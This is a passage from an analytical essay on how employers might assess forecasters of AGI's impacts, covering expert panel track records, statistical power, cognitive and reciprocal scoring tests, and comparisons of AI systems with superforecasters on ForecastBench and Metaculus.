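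Most of the panel's questions resolve at the end of 2026, in 2030 or in 2040, so the panel doesn't yet have a full track record. A few forecasts have already turned out too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

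The experts' median forecast was too low, but how far too low is uncertain. One commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so the experts missed by about three problems. On a 15-problem test, a score of one third has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The question also asks for the best score by any system, and the highest of several scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

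A similar thing happened with forecasts of METR's time horizon, here the longest software task that an AI system can complete with 80% success. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what it would be by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

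Extrapolating a trend might not have produced a better forecast than the panel's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for its 50% horizon over 2019 to 2025. Growth at that rate from 1.5 hours in April gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, the same as the experts' median. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and growth at that rate gives about 6 hours. The forecast therefore depended mainly on how many years of data the forecaster used.

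AI systems also improved faster than the panel expected on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 the median expert predicted that AI systems would reach 75% on its first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These early checks can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high, because the best score so far never goes down. Anyone who collects surprises in mid-2026 will therefore find only underestimates, even if overestimates are just as common. A fair assessment has to wait for the deadline and include every question.

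The results are more mixed for a 2025 survey whose forecast deadline has passed. Besides the overestimate on SWE-bench, Epoch AI reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also nearly right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but it was 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 points too low for OSWorld, a test of computer use. Respondents had chosen to take a survey about AI progress, so they probably followed the field more closely than a typical economist does.

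The panel has raised its rating of AI's likely impact by 2040. It uses a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, which fits the idea that they had underestimated AI. But the ratings can't yet be checked against AI's actual impact, and both groups may have overreacted to the same news.

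### Forecasts of social effects

An expert on AGI's impacts has to predict effects on society as well as test scores. The panel has made many forecasts about society, but few will resolve soon. The table shows some of the median expert's forecasts for 2030.

| Measure | Level when asked | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
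| Share of American electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% |
| Share of adults who say they use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Share of new hires at 15 large technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | about 7% |

The first row shows how hard these forecasts are to score fairly. The experts saw a starting level of 2%, taken from an early version of an economics paper. That estimate was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the table uses the midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who answered 18% was predicting ninefold growth from the figure shown, but the same answer now means a little over fourfold growth. If the result for 2030 is 30%, we can't tell how much of the error came from the expert's judgement and how much from a bad baseline, a problem that benchmark scores rarely have.

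The panel's hiring forecasts can be tested sooner, because they include forecasts for 2026. In 2019 and 2023, 15% of these companies' new hires had a year's experience or less. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while the median superforecaster expects it to recover to 10%. A forecaster could be right about the share but wrong about AI's effect on it. Some panelists thought AI would keep junior hiring low, but others pointed to the wider economy, and we can't tell from the share alone who was right.

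The little evidence we have about social forecasts isn't encouraging. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that respondents to the 2025 survey were, in aggregate, about right on benchmarks but overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention for the same year, so it barely counts as separate evidence. Still, these errors suggest that people who follow AI closely expect others to notice it sooner than those others actually do.

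EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of forecasting in general, covering about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. So a forecaster who is well calibrated overall may still be biased on the few questions an employer cares about most, and the employer should score those separately.

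More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including those on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. These will test forecasts of AI's economic effects over eight years. Another question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The question is easy to judge, but the answer depends on one philosopher's opinion.

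The panel's own question about AGI also depends on opinion, because the answer rests on whether most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The experts gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. For this question, AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

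### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an employer wants to find the better forecaster of two candidates. Both candidates answer the same yes-or-no questions, and one's Brier score is truly 0.02 lower on average. That difference is realistic, since the Good Judgment Project's hour of training improved scores by about 0.02 on the simpler Brier scale in the project's first year.

The difference between their scores will vary a lot from question to question. If one candidate says 80% and the other 70%, the first leads by 0.05 when the event happens and trails by 0.15 when it doesn't. Assume that these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the true difference, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good candidates. The number of independent questions required is

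$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 440$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. An employer who found five independent questions a month would need more than seven years to find enough.

Real questions come in clusters. Ten questions about next year's AI benchmarks all depend on how fast language models improve, so a candidate who is wrong about one will probably be wrong about several. If the paired differences within a cluster of ten have a correlation of 0.3, the test is worth

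$$\frac{440}{1+(10-1)\times 0.3} = \frac{440}{3.7} \approx 119$$

independent questions. The chance of detecting the better candidate falls from 80% to about 31%. Restoring it takes about 1,630 questions. The same formula applies to the tournament's four AI surprises. If their correlation was 0.8, they were worth about 1.2 independent results.

A test with fewer questions can still detect bigger differences. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says around 100 questions are needed to distinguish between forecasters reliably. Under the assumptions above, 100 independent questions would detect a difference of 0.042. The tournament's 38 questions would detect only differences of 0.068 or more, and less reliably if the questions were correlated. These figures are for comparing two individuals. Comparing two large groups is easier because individual quirks average out, which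 is why Mellers and colleagues could separate the 100 best forecasters from the 100 worst so early.

An employer who tests many candidates at once may also mistake luck for skill. If 50 equally skilled people take a test equivalent to 119 independent questions, the top scorer will probably look about 0.02 better than average by luck alone, which is as large as the real difference the employer was trying to find. The employer should give the top few candidates a second set of questions and ignore their first scores.

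Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) describe identifying elite forecasters as a process involving thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years, and warn that projects with fewer questions may identify the best people less reliably. It can be hard to tell whether even professionals forecast better than their competitors. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) explains that professional forecasters' lead over AI systems in Metaculus's contest that summer was tiny compared with the variation between questions.

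An employer who can't wait for track records can start with other evidence. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits help predict who will forecast well when there is little past performance to judge, and that past performance becomes the better predictor as results accumulate. So an employer might choose the first candidates with reasoning tests, then give the tests less weight every few months.

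The employer can also learn more from the same number of questions by spreading them across more topics. If questions on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3, ten of them are worth 2.7 independent questions, and twenty are worth only 3.0. With two questions on each of 220 topics, rather than ten on each of 44, the 440 questions are worth about 338 independent ones. For AGI's impacts, that means writing fewer questions about benchmarks and more about hospital purchasing, electricity prices, court rulings, school policies and union contracts.

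## Testing people before outcomes are known

Most employers can't wait seven years to find out which of two candidates forecasts better. Track records are also weak evidence of skill at two of the job's four tasks, finding unasked questions and judging interventions.

Atanasov and Himmelstein point out in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) that research on crowd forecasting has mostly taken individual forecasters' skill as given. Some researchers now try to measure that skill quickly, although past accuracy is still the best predictor, according to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho's *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021).

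### An hour of puzzles and forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Forecasting Proficiency Test takes an hour and combines reasoning tasks with forecasts about real events. In one reasoning task, people revise a probability as new evidence comes in. Another tests for denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. The paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

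Variance measures how widely people's accuracy scores spread around the average. Test scores that explain 75% of it have a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. If we predict each person's accuracy from their test score, our typical error is half what it would be if we assumed everyone was average. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the person with the higher test score in a random pair is the better forecaster about 83% of the time.

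The percentage would probably be lower for job candidates, who are more alike than the people in a large study. Suppose the spread of candidates' test scores is a fraction *k* of the spread in the study, and the prediction errors stay the same size. The test then explains

$$\frac{0.75k^2}{0.25+0.75k^2}$$

of the variance in the candidates' accuracy. If their scores vary half as much, that is 43%.

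The test has also been checked only against short-range forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes a study in which 1,194 people forecast quantities from finance, politics, technology and energy in seven weekly rounds. The last round was a month before the answers came in, so the earliest forecasts looked about ten weeks ahead. The study can't show whether the test predicts accuracy over ten years, and there is little other evidence. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that few people have a public record of scored forecasts over more than about a year.

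An employer can mark the puzzles immediately but has to wait for the forecasts to resolve. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the puzzles alone predict forecasting accuracy. A group of 170 people from Facebook took a battery of cognitive tests, and the 1,194 people in the larger study took it later. Scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.7 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. At a correlation of 0.67, the scores explain 45% of the variance in accuracy, and picking the higher scorer of two random forecasters would identify the better one about 73% of the time.

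The full battery took about 103 minutes. A 17-minute selection, including tests of numeracy, vocabulary and denominator neglect, still correlated at 0.61 with accuracy in the first group.

Merkle and colleagues also designed an adaptive version, in which each person's results determine which test they take next. In their model, a person's expected score on a test, as a fraction of the maximum, is

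$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta+\alpha\theta)}}$$

Here *θ* is the person's ability in standard deviations above the average, *β* is how easy the test is, and *α* is how sharply it separates people of different ability. On an easy test with *β* and *α* both equal to 1, someone one standard deviation below average should score 50%, an average person 73%, someone one standard deviation above average 88%, and someone two above 95%. This test separates weak people from average ones much better than it separates good people from excellent ones, so anyone who does well on it should take a harder test next.

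Everyone starts with the test that reveals most about someone of average ability. A computer estimates their ability from the result, chooses the remaining test that reveals most about someone of that ability, and repeats the process. Merkle and colleagues simulated this using existing results from 146 people in the first group, but haven't yet tried it on new people. Scores on the first test alone had a correlation of more than 0.5 with accuracy, and after about an hour of testing, further tests added little. The computer chose much the same order for most people, so a fixed list might do nearly as well.

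Most cognitive tests in the battery give more information about people of below-average ability than about people above it, so they are least useful for comparing the strong candidates an employer most wants to compare. The Forecasting Proficiency Test is more encouraging, because the top 20% of scorers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But a third of superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile, so an employer who interviewed only the top quarter would have missed them.

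Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023), in *Good judgment*, describe another puzzle on which good forecasters do only slightly better than other people. Participants choose which probabilities they need to judge a hypothesis, and most people leave out the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were false. Superforecasters chose correctly 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%.

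Candidates may also have seen the puzzles before. Yagudin and colleagues say that about half of new participants already know the best-known test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people override a tempting wrong answer. They report a correlation of only 0.39 between people's calibration inside and outside their field, so someone who is well calibrated on general knowledge may still be overconfident about AI.

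### Predicting other people's forecasts

Intersubjective scoring compares a person's forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. For example, the tester might score each forecast against the average forecast of a large crowd, since that average is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members.

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters try to predict what another group will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest dividing people with good track records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more money the closer they get. If someone predicts 0.12 and the median is 0.30, the squared error is

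$$(0.12-0.30)^2 = 0.0324$$

Ideally, people who expect the other group to work carefully will predict its answer by looking for the right one. Karger and colleagues admit that everyone could also do well by agreeing on a low-effort guess. They argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious can prevent this, provided everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. That assumption is reasonable for next month's oil price but much less so for AGI, where careful people have given estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of 100.

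In a June 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned some people to compete for prizes for the most accurate forecasts, and others for prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a superforecaster panel. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, people trying to match the panel were about as accurate as those trying to match the outcomes (−0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better), and both groups did better than the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people trying to match the panel did slightly worse than those trying to match the outcomes.

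This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast carefully over a few weeks. But an employer wants to know whether people with good reciprocal scores are good forecasters. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues address this more directly in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*. They asked two samples, of 1,010 and 42 people, to make forecasts and then predict the forecasts of the average forecaster and of superforecasters. People who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to make accurate forecasts.

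The connection can break down when the other group is wrong. Suppose the true probability in the example is 0.12. The person who said 0.12 was exactly right, but someone who said 0.30 would get a perfect reciprocal score. If *p* is the true probability and *b* is the other group's error, a forecast *f* has a reciprocal score of

$$(f-p-b)^2$$

This is lowest when *f* = *p* + *b*, so a person who makes the same mistake as the group gets the best score. If the forecasts were scored against the outcome instead, the forecast of 0.12 would have an expected Brier score of 0.106 and the forecast of 0.30 would have 0.138. The difference is again 0.0324, but now the person who was right has the better score.

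A second study by Karger and colleagues shows how this can happen. In August 2020, they asked two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters to predict American deaths from COVID-19, and how 13 policies would change them. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Yet their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, when the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Anyone who had predicted the true numbers would have got a bad reciprocal score.

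Their ranking of the policies is harder to judge. The teams thought that banning large gatherings would have relatively little effect, and later research found the same. But they also thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. The teams were considering a stricter order than most real ones, so they may still have been right.

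Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using knowledge that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group someone will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the score depends on the group's median, so whoever finds the information also has to convince many of the others. That may be easy with a newspaper article in an obscure language and hard with a new argument about AGI.

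The 2022 existential risk tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median was 0.088%.

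*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treated this pattern as a reason to trust the lower estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which would help a superforecaster with a typical low estimate score well and make one with an unusually high estimate score badly.

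An employer can still use reciprocal scoring to test how well a candidate knows other people's views. For example, candidates could predict the median answers of LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public before the next survey's results are published. Someone who predicts all three groups well has some of the scholastic expertise that Muehlhauser asked for. If a candidate does well only on the superforecasters, they may have had too little exposure to the other groups' views.

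### Checking that the numbers fit together

A consistency test asks for several forecasts that the rules of probability connect. Suppose a candidate gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. They think mass unemployment by 2040 has a 60% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of mass unemployment must then be

$$0.5\times0.6 + 0.5\times0.05 = 0.325$$

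If the candidate said 15% when asked about mass unemployment alone, their forecasts are incoherent.

A candidate who bet on these numbers would be certain to lose money. If they put the probability of mass unemployment at 15%, they should be willing to sell for £15 a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. They should also be willing to buy two tickets, one for £30 that pays £100 if it happens after AGI arrives, and one for £2.50 that pays £100 if it happens without AGI. If there is mass unemployment, the £100 they collect on one of the tickets they bought covers the £100 they owe on the ticket they sold. Otherwise, none of the tickets pays out. Either way, they have paid £32.50 and received £15, so they lose £17.50.

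The calculation shows that the forecasts are inconsistent, but not which one to change. The candidate could keep the 15% by lowering the chance of AGI to about 18%, or by lowering the chance of mass unemployment after AGI to 25%. These are very different views of the future, and the candidate's reasons for choosing one will probably reveal more than the original mistake.

The tester should allow for rounding. If the candidate rounded the first three probabilities to the nearest 5%, the overall figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 36%, so an answer of 30% would be fine. The tester should also ask the questions an hour or so apart and define mass unemployment the same way each time. If the definition varies, a careful candidate may seem incoherent only because they understood the term differently.

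Some checks need no arithmetic. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, but one participant in the 2022 tournament recalled people giving the earlier date a higher probability.

There is some evidence that coherent people forecast better. Himmelstein and colleagues list coherence among the traits that predict accuracy. Merkle and colleagues included a coherence test in their battery, and in the first group its scores correlated at 0.47 or 0.48 with tests of pattern recognition, number series and denominator neglect. The coherence test therefore seems to partly measure the same reasoning ability as those tests, so an employer who already uses them may learn little more from it.

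A candidate can be coherent and wrong, like Larrick and Feiler's astrologer. With the same conditional probabilities as before, someone who gives AGI a 1% chance should give mass unemployment about a 6% chance, and someone who gives AGI a 99% chance should give it 59%. Both pass the coherence test, as does a candidate who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question.

Candidates can also pass by using a calculator. If an employer checks their published forecasts instead, someone with 200 forecasts has had far more chances to contradict themselves than someone with five. It is fairer to count contradictions as a share of the pairs or groups of forecasts that could have contradicted each other.

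### Reputation and judged reasoning

Employers can also ask respected people in the field which of their colleagues they respect. This takes little effort, and colleagues may know things that no test measures, such as whether someone admits mistakes. But Ericsson warned against relying on peer recognition, and Yagudin and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Burgman and others in which experts' rankings of each other were a poor guide to performance.

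Selection effects are one reason for this. People can become well known by being accurate or by being entertaining. A dull writer has to be quite accurate to get noticed, but an entertaining one doesn't. So even if accuracy and charm are unrelated in general, the most charming people on a list of well-known experts may be less accurate than the others. An employer who interviews people from the list and hires the most impressive speaker will make the problem worse.

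Recommendations may also come from a single social circle. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. Five referees from that circle don't give an employer five independent opinions. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people who study these risks have good reasons to go to such meetups. A small group of researchers, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, also produced most of the evidence for the tests in this section, so that evidence isn't fully independent either.

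Employers' interests can influence which experts they hire. An AI company may prefer experts who expect its products to be useful and manageable, while a charity that campaigns against AI risks may prefer experts who expect disaster. Even employers who honestly try to hire the people with the soundest reasoning will tend to choose people who agree with them. After a few years, an organisation's staff will all share its assumptions, and outsiders may mistake their agreement for evidence that those assumptions are correct.

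Judges can also mistake confidence for skill. Suppose two candidates forecast ten events, each with a true probability of 70%. One says 70% every time and the other says 95%. About seven of the events happen, so an employer who counts whose forecast was closer will prefer the more confident candidate by about seven to three. But the candidate who said 70% has the better expected Brier score, because the other's errors are so large when an event doesn't happen.

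Judging candidates by their written reasoning instead of their reputation may not be safer. In Karvetski and colleagues' analysis of the Good Judgment Project, training improved people's explanations without making the newcomers clearly more accurate. Good explanations still help an employer who has to defend a decision, and they let other people find errors.

An employer can at least check whether the judges favour essays they agree with. Each candidate writes the best case for expecting mass unemployment after AGI and the best case against. Two judges with opposing views mark all the essays without knowing who wrote them. Suppose the judge who expects mass unemployment gives the essays for it an average of 7.4 out of 10 and the essays against it 6.1. The same people wrote both sets, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. If the other judge also prefers the essays for mass unemployment,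 that side probably has better arguments or is easier to write about. If each judge prefers their own side, their opinions are affecting the marks.

### Which tasks have a test

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests extending intersubjective scoring to tasks that produce no Brier scores. Forecasters would predict how other forecasters will rate the informativeness of a question, the insight in an explanation, or the amount by which an intervention reduces risk. The paper acknowledges that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

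This seems more promising for comparing known interventions than for finding unasked questions. People often overlook an important question because they don't see why it matters, and a panel would then rate it low for the same reason. A panel in 1997 might well have found Bostrom's question about machines that rewire themselves uninformative.

The table shows how each kind of test applies to the four tasks. A test is validated if researchers have compared its results with people's measured success at the task.

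| Task | Ability tests | Reciprocal scoring | Consistency checks | Reputation and judged reasoning | Validated test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI progress | Predict accuracy on mixed topics up to about ten weeks ahead | Good scores go with accuracy on short-range questions | Catch contradictions between dates | Poor guide to accuracy | Only for short-range forecasting in general |
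| Forecasting social effects | Same evidence, none of it about AGI | Shows knowledge of other people's views | Catch contradictions between conditional forecasts | Favours confidence and agreement | Only for short-range forecasting in general |
| Finding unasked questions | No evidence | Proposed, but may penalise original questions | Don't apply | Judges can recognise some successes years later | None |
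| Judging interventions | No evidence | Two teams agreed about COVID-19 policies, but nobody can fully check their ranking | Catch estimates of benefit that can't all be true | Favours the employer's existing plans | None |

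## Dividing the work between people and AI forecasters

Short-range forecasting is the only part of the job with a validated test, and AI systems have become very good at it. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI forecast from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the two are equally accurate, an employer may question the need to train people.

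### How ForecastBench works

The main evidence that people and AI forecasters are equally accurate comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Earlier tests used questions with known answers, which a model might have seen in its training data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using only questions about future events, with a new set every two weeks.

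There are two kinds of questions. A computer generates dataset questions from public statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each one, forecasters give up to eight probabilities, for dates between 7 days and 10 years ahead. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market's price (or the site's crowd forecast) as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due.

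Members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions in July 2024. The best language models at the time did about as well as the public's median forecast and clearly worse than the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters' scores on the leaderboard still come from that one round.

Later AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the benchmark's code to explain how. On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative score therefore beats the market. The leaderboard converts the average into an index on which higher is better:

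$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted score}+C}\right)$$

Here *C* is the market's average squared error, which was about 0.077 in August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gave them an index of 75.6, and the best AI system's score of −0.0220 gave it an index of 76.6.

*C* changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April, so someone comparing the two dates might think they had got worse, although their adjusted score hadn't changed.

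### What was equal in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a small difference either way.

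AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system was the first the institute reported as ranking above them on market questions, which it considers a better test of judgement about unusual events. The institute warned that its comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are better evidence that AI systems match the superforecasters than that they outperform them.

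The claim is also about short-range forecasts. Cassi's leading entry dates from 10 May, so if the benchmark still uses the dates in its original design, only that entry's 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have resolved by mid-July. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts don't resolve until July 2027.

Even so, AI systems improved faster than many people expected. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while Tyler Cowen said one or two. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

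### The objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it stands to lose customers if AI forecasts just as well. The AI startups have the opposite interest. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that the institute compared new AI systems with people who forecast once, two years earlier, and largely alone. Good Judgment's forecasters discuss questions and update their answers, and the Good Judgment Project found that people in teams were more accurate.

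A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results thought it was unfair to AI to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The more serious worry is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

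Dominus tested whether any forecasters beat the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters', 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The test used the price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price forecasters "were shown", which was ten days older and somewhat less accurate. About 75% of the leaderboard's entries did no better than that older price. A system with web access could have looked up a newer price, so the harder standard isn't unreasonable.

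Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the newer price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had done so well.

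The benchmark's own simple models did much better when they were given a market price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. The competing systems are more sophisticated and may do much better than 51.5 without a price, but their makers haven't published a comparison of their scores with and without one. That comparison is important for people studying AGI's impacts, because most of the questions they face have no market price.

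Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved their Brier score by only 0.0064, and one meeting can't show that such confidence was justified.

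### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, and the professionals can discuss each question with each other, which meets part of Good Judgment's complaint. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

$$100 \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for it}}$$

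A negative average means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | Did the professionals win significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is as if the bots gave 18% less probability than the professionals to the actual outcome, and −0.26 is as if they gave 0.3% less. Wilson also reports that the four best individuals in the summer were all professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an employer shouldn't average every available system.

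Metaculus also runs a seasonal public cup. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data, according to the Hindustan Times. Entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup's questions cover only four months. The summer comparison with professionals, published on 1 December, is the better guide to how AI compares with top human forecasters, and it suggests they are about equal.

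Human forecasters already use AI for research, so the professionals' scores may partly reflect its help.

### What this evidence leaves out

AI is most useful for forecasting AGI's impacts when there are many short questions to answer and a lot to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. AI can do similar research to find base rates for every step of a forecast, and update the forecast whenever news arrives.

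AI systems can also practise by forecasting past events, which people can't do in the same way because they can't forget what happened. A developer can give a system only the information available before an event, score its forecast, change its instructions and run it again.

None of this shows how well AI systems handle the harder questions about AGI, many of which are conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Policymakers usually also want to know about causes. Suppose a system predicts high unemployment if governments pause AI development. The forecast could be right even if the pause saved jobs, because governments might pause only after AI had already put many people out of work. The institute is studying this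 problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay after changing a single decision.

AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says they have underestimated it, as top human forecasters have. This may again be one large correlated mistake, but some of the experts it consulted suspect that starting from base rates works badly in this field. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much, because the system then gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what else would change.

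Practice on short-range questions may even teach people the wrong habit for long-range ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months but possibly a bad one for longer periods. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, shows that Metaculus gives its own bots a similar rule in their instructions: "the world changes slowly most of the time". That rule may work for a three-month tournament but lead to poor forecasts about the years after AGI arrives.

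### Is human skill proven there?

People have one advantage in the evidence, because some of their long-range forecasts have been scored. Tetlock's nuclear experts beat base rates over 25 years, and no AI forecaster has existed long enough to be tested over that period. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts that span years. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch argues that where data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition".

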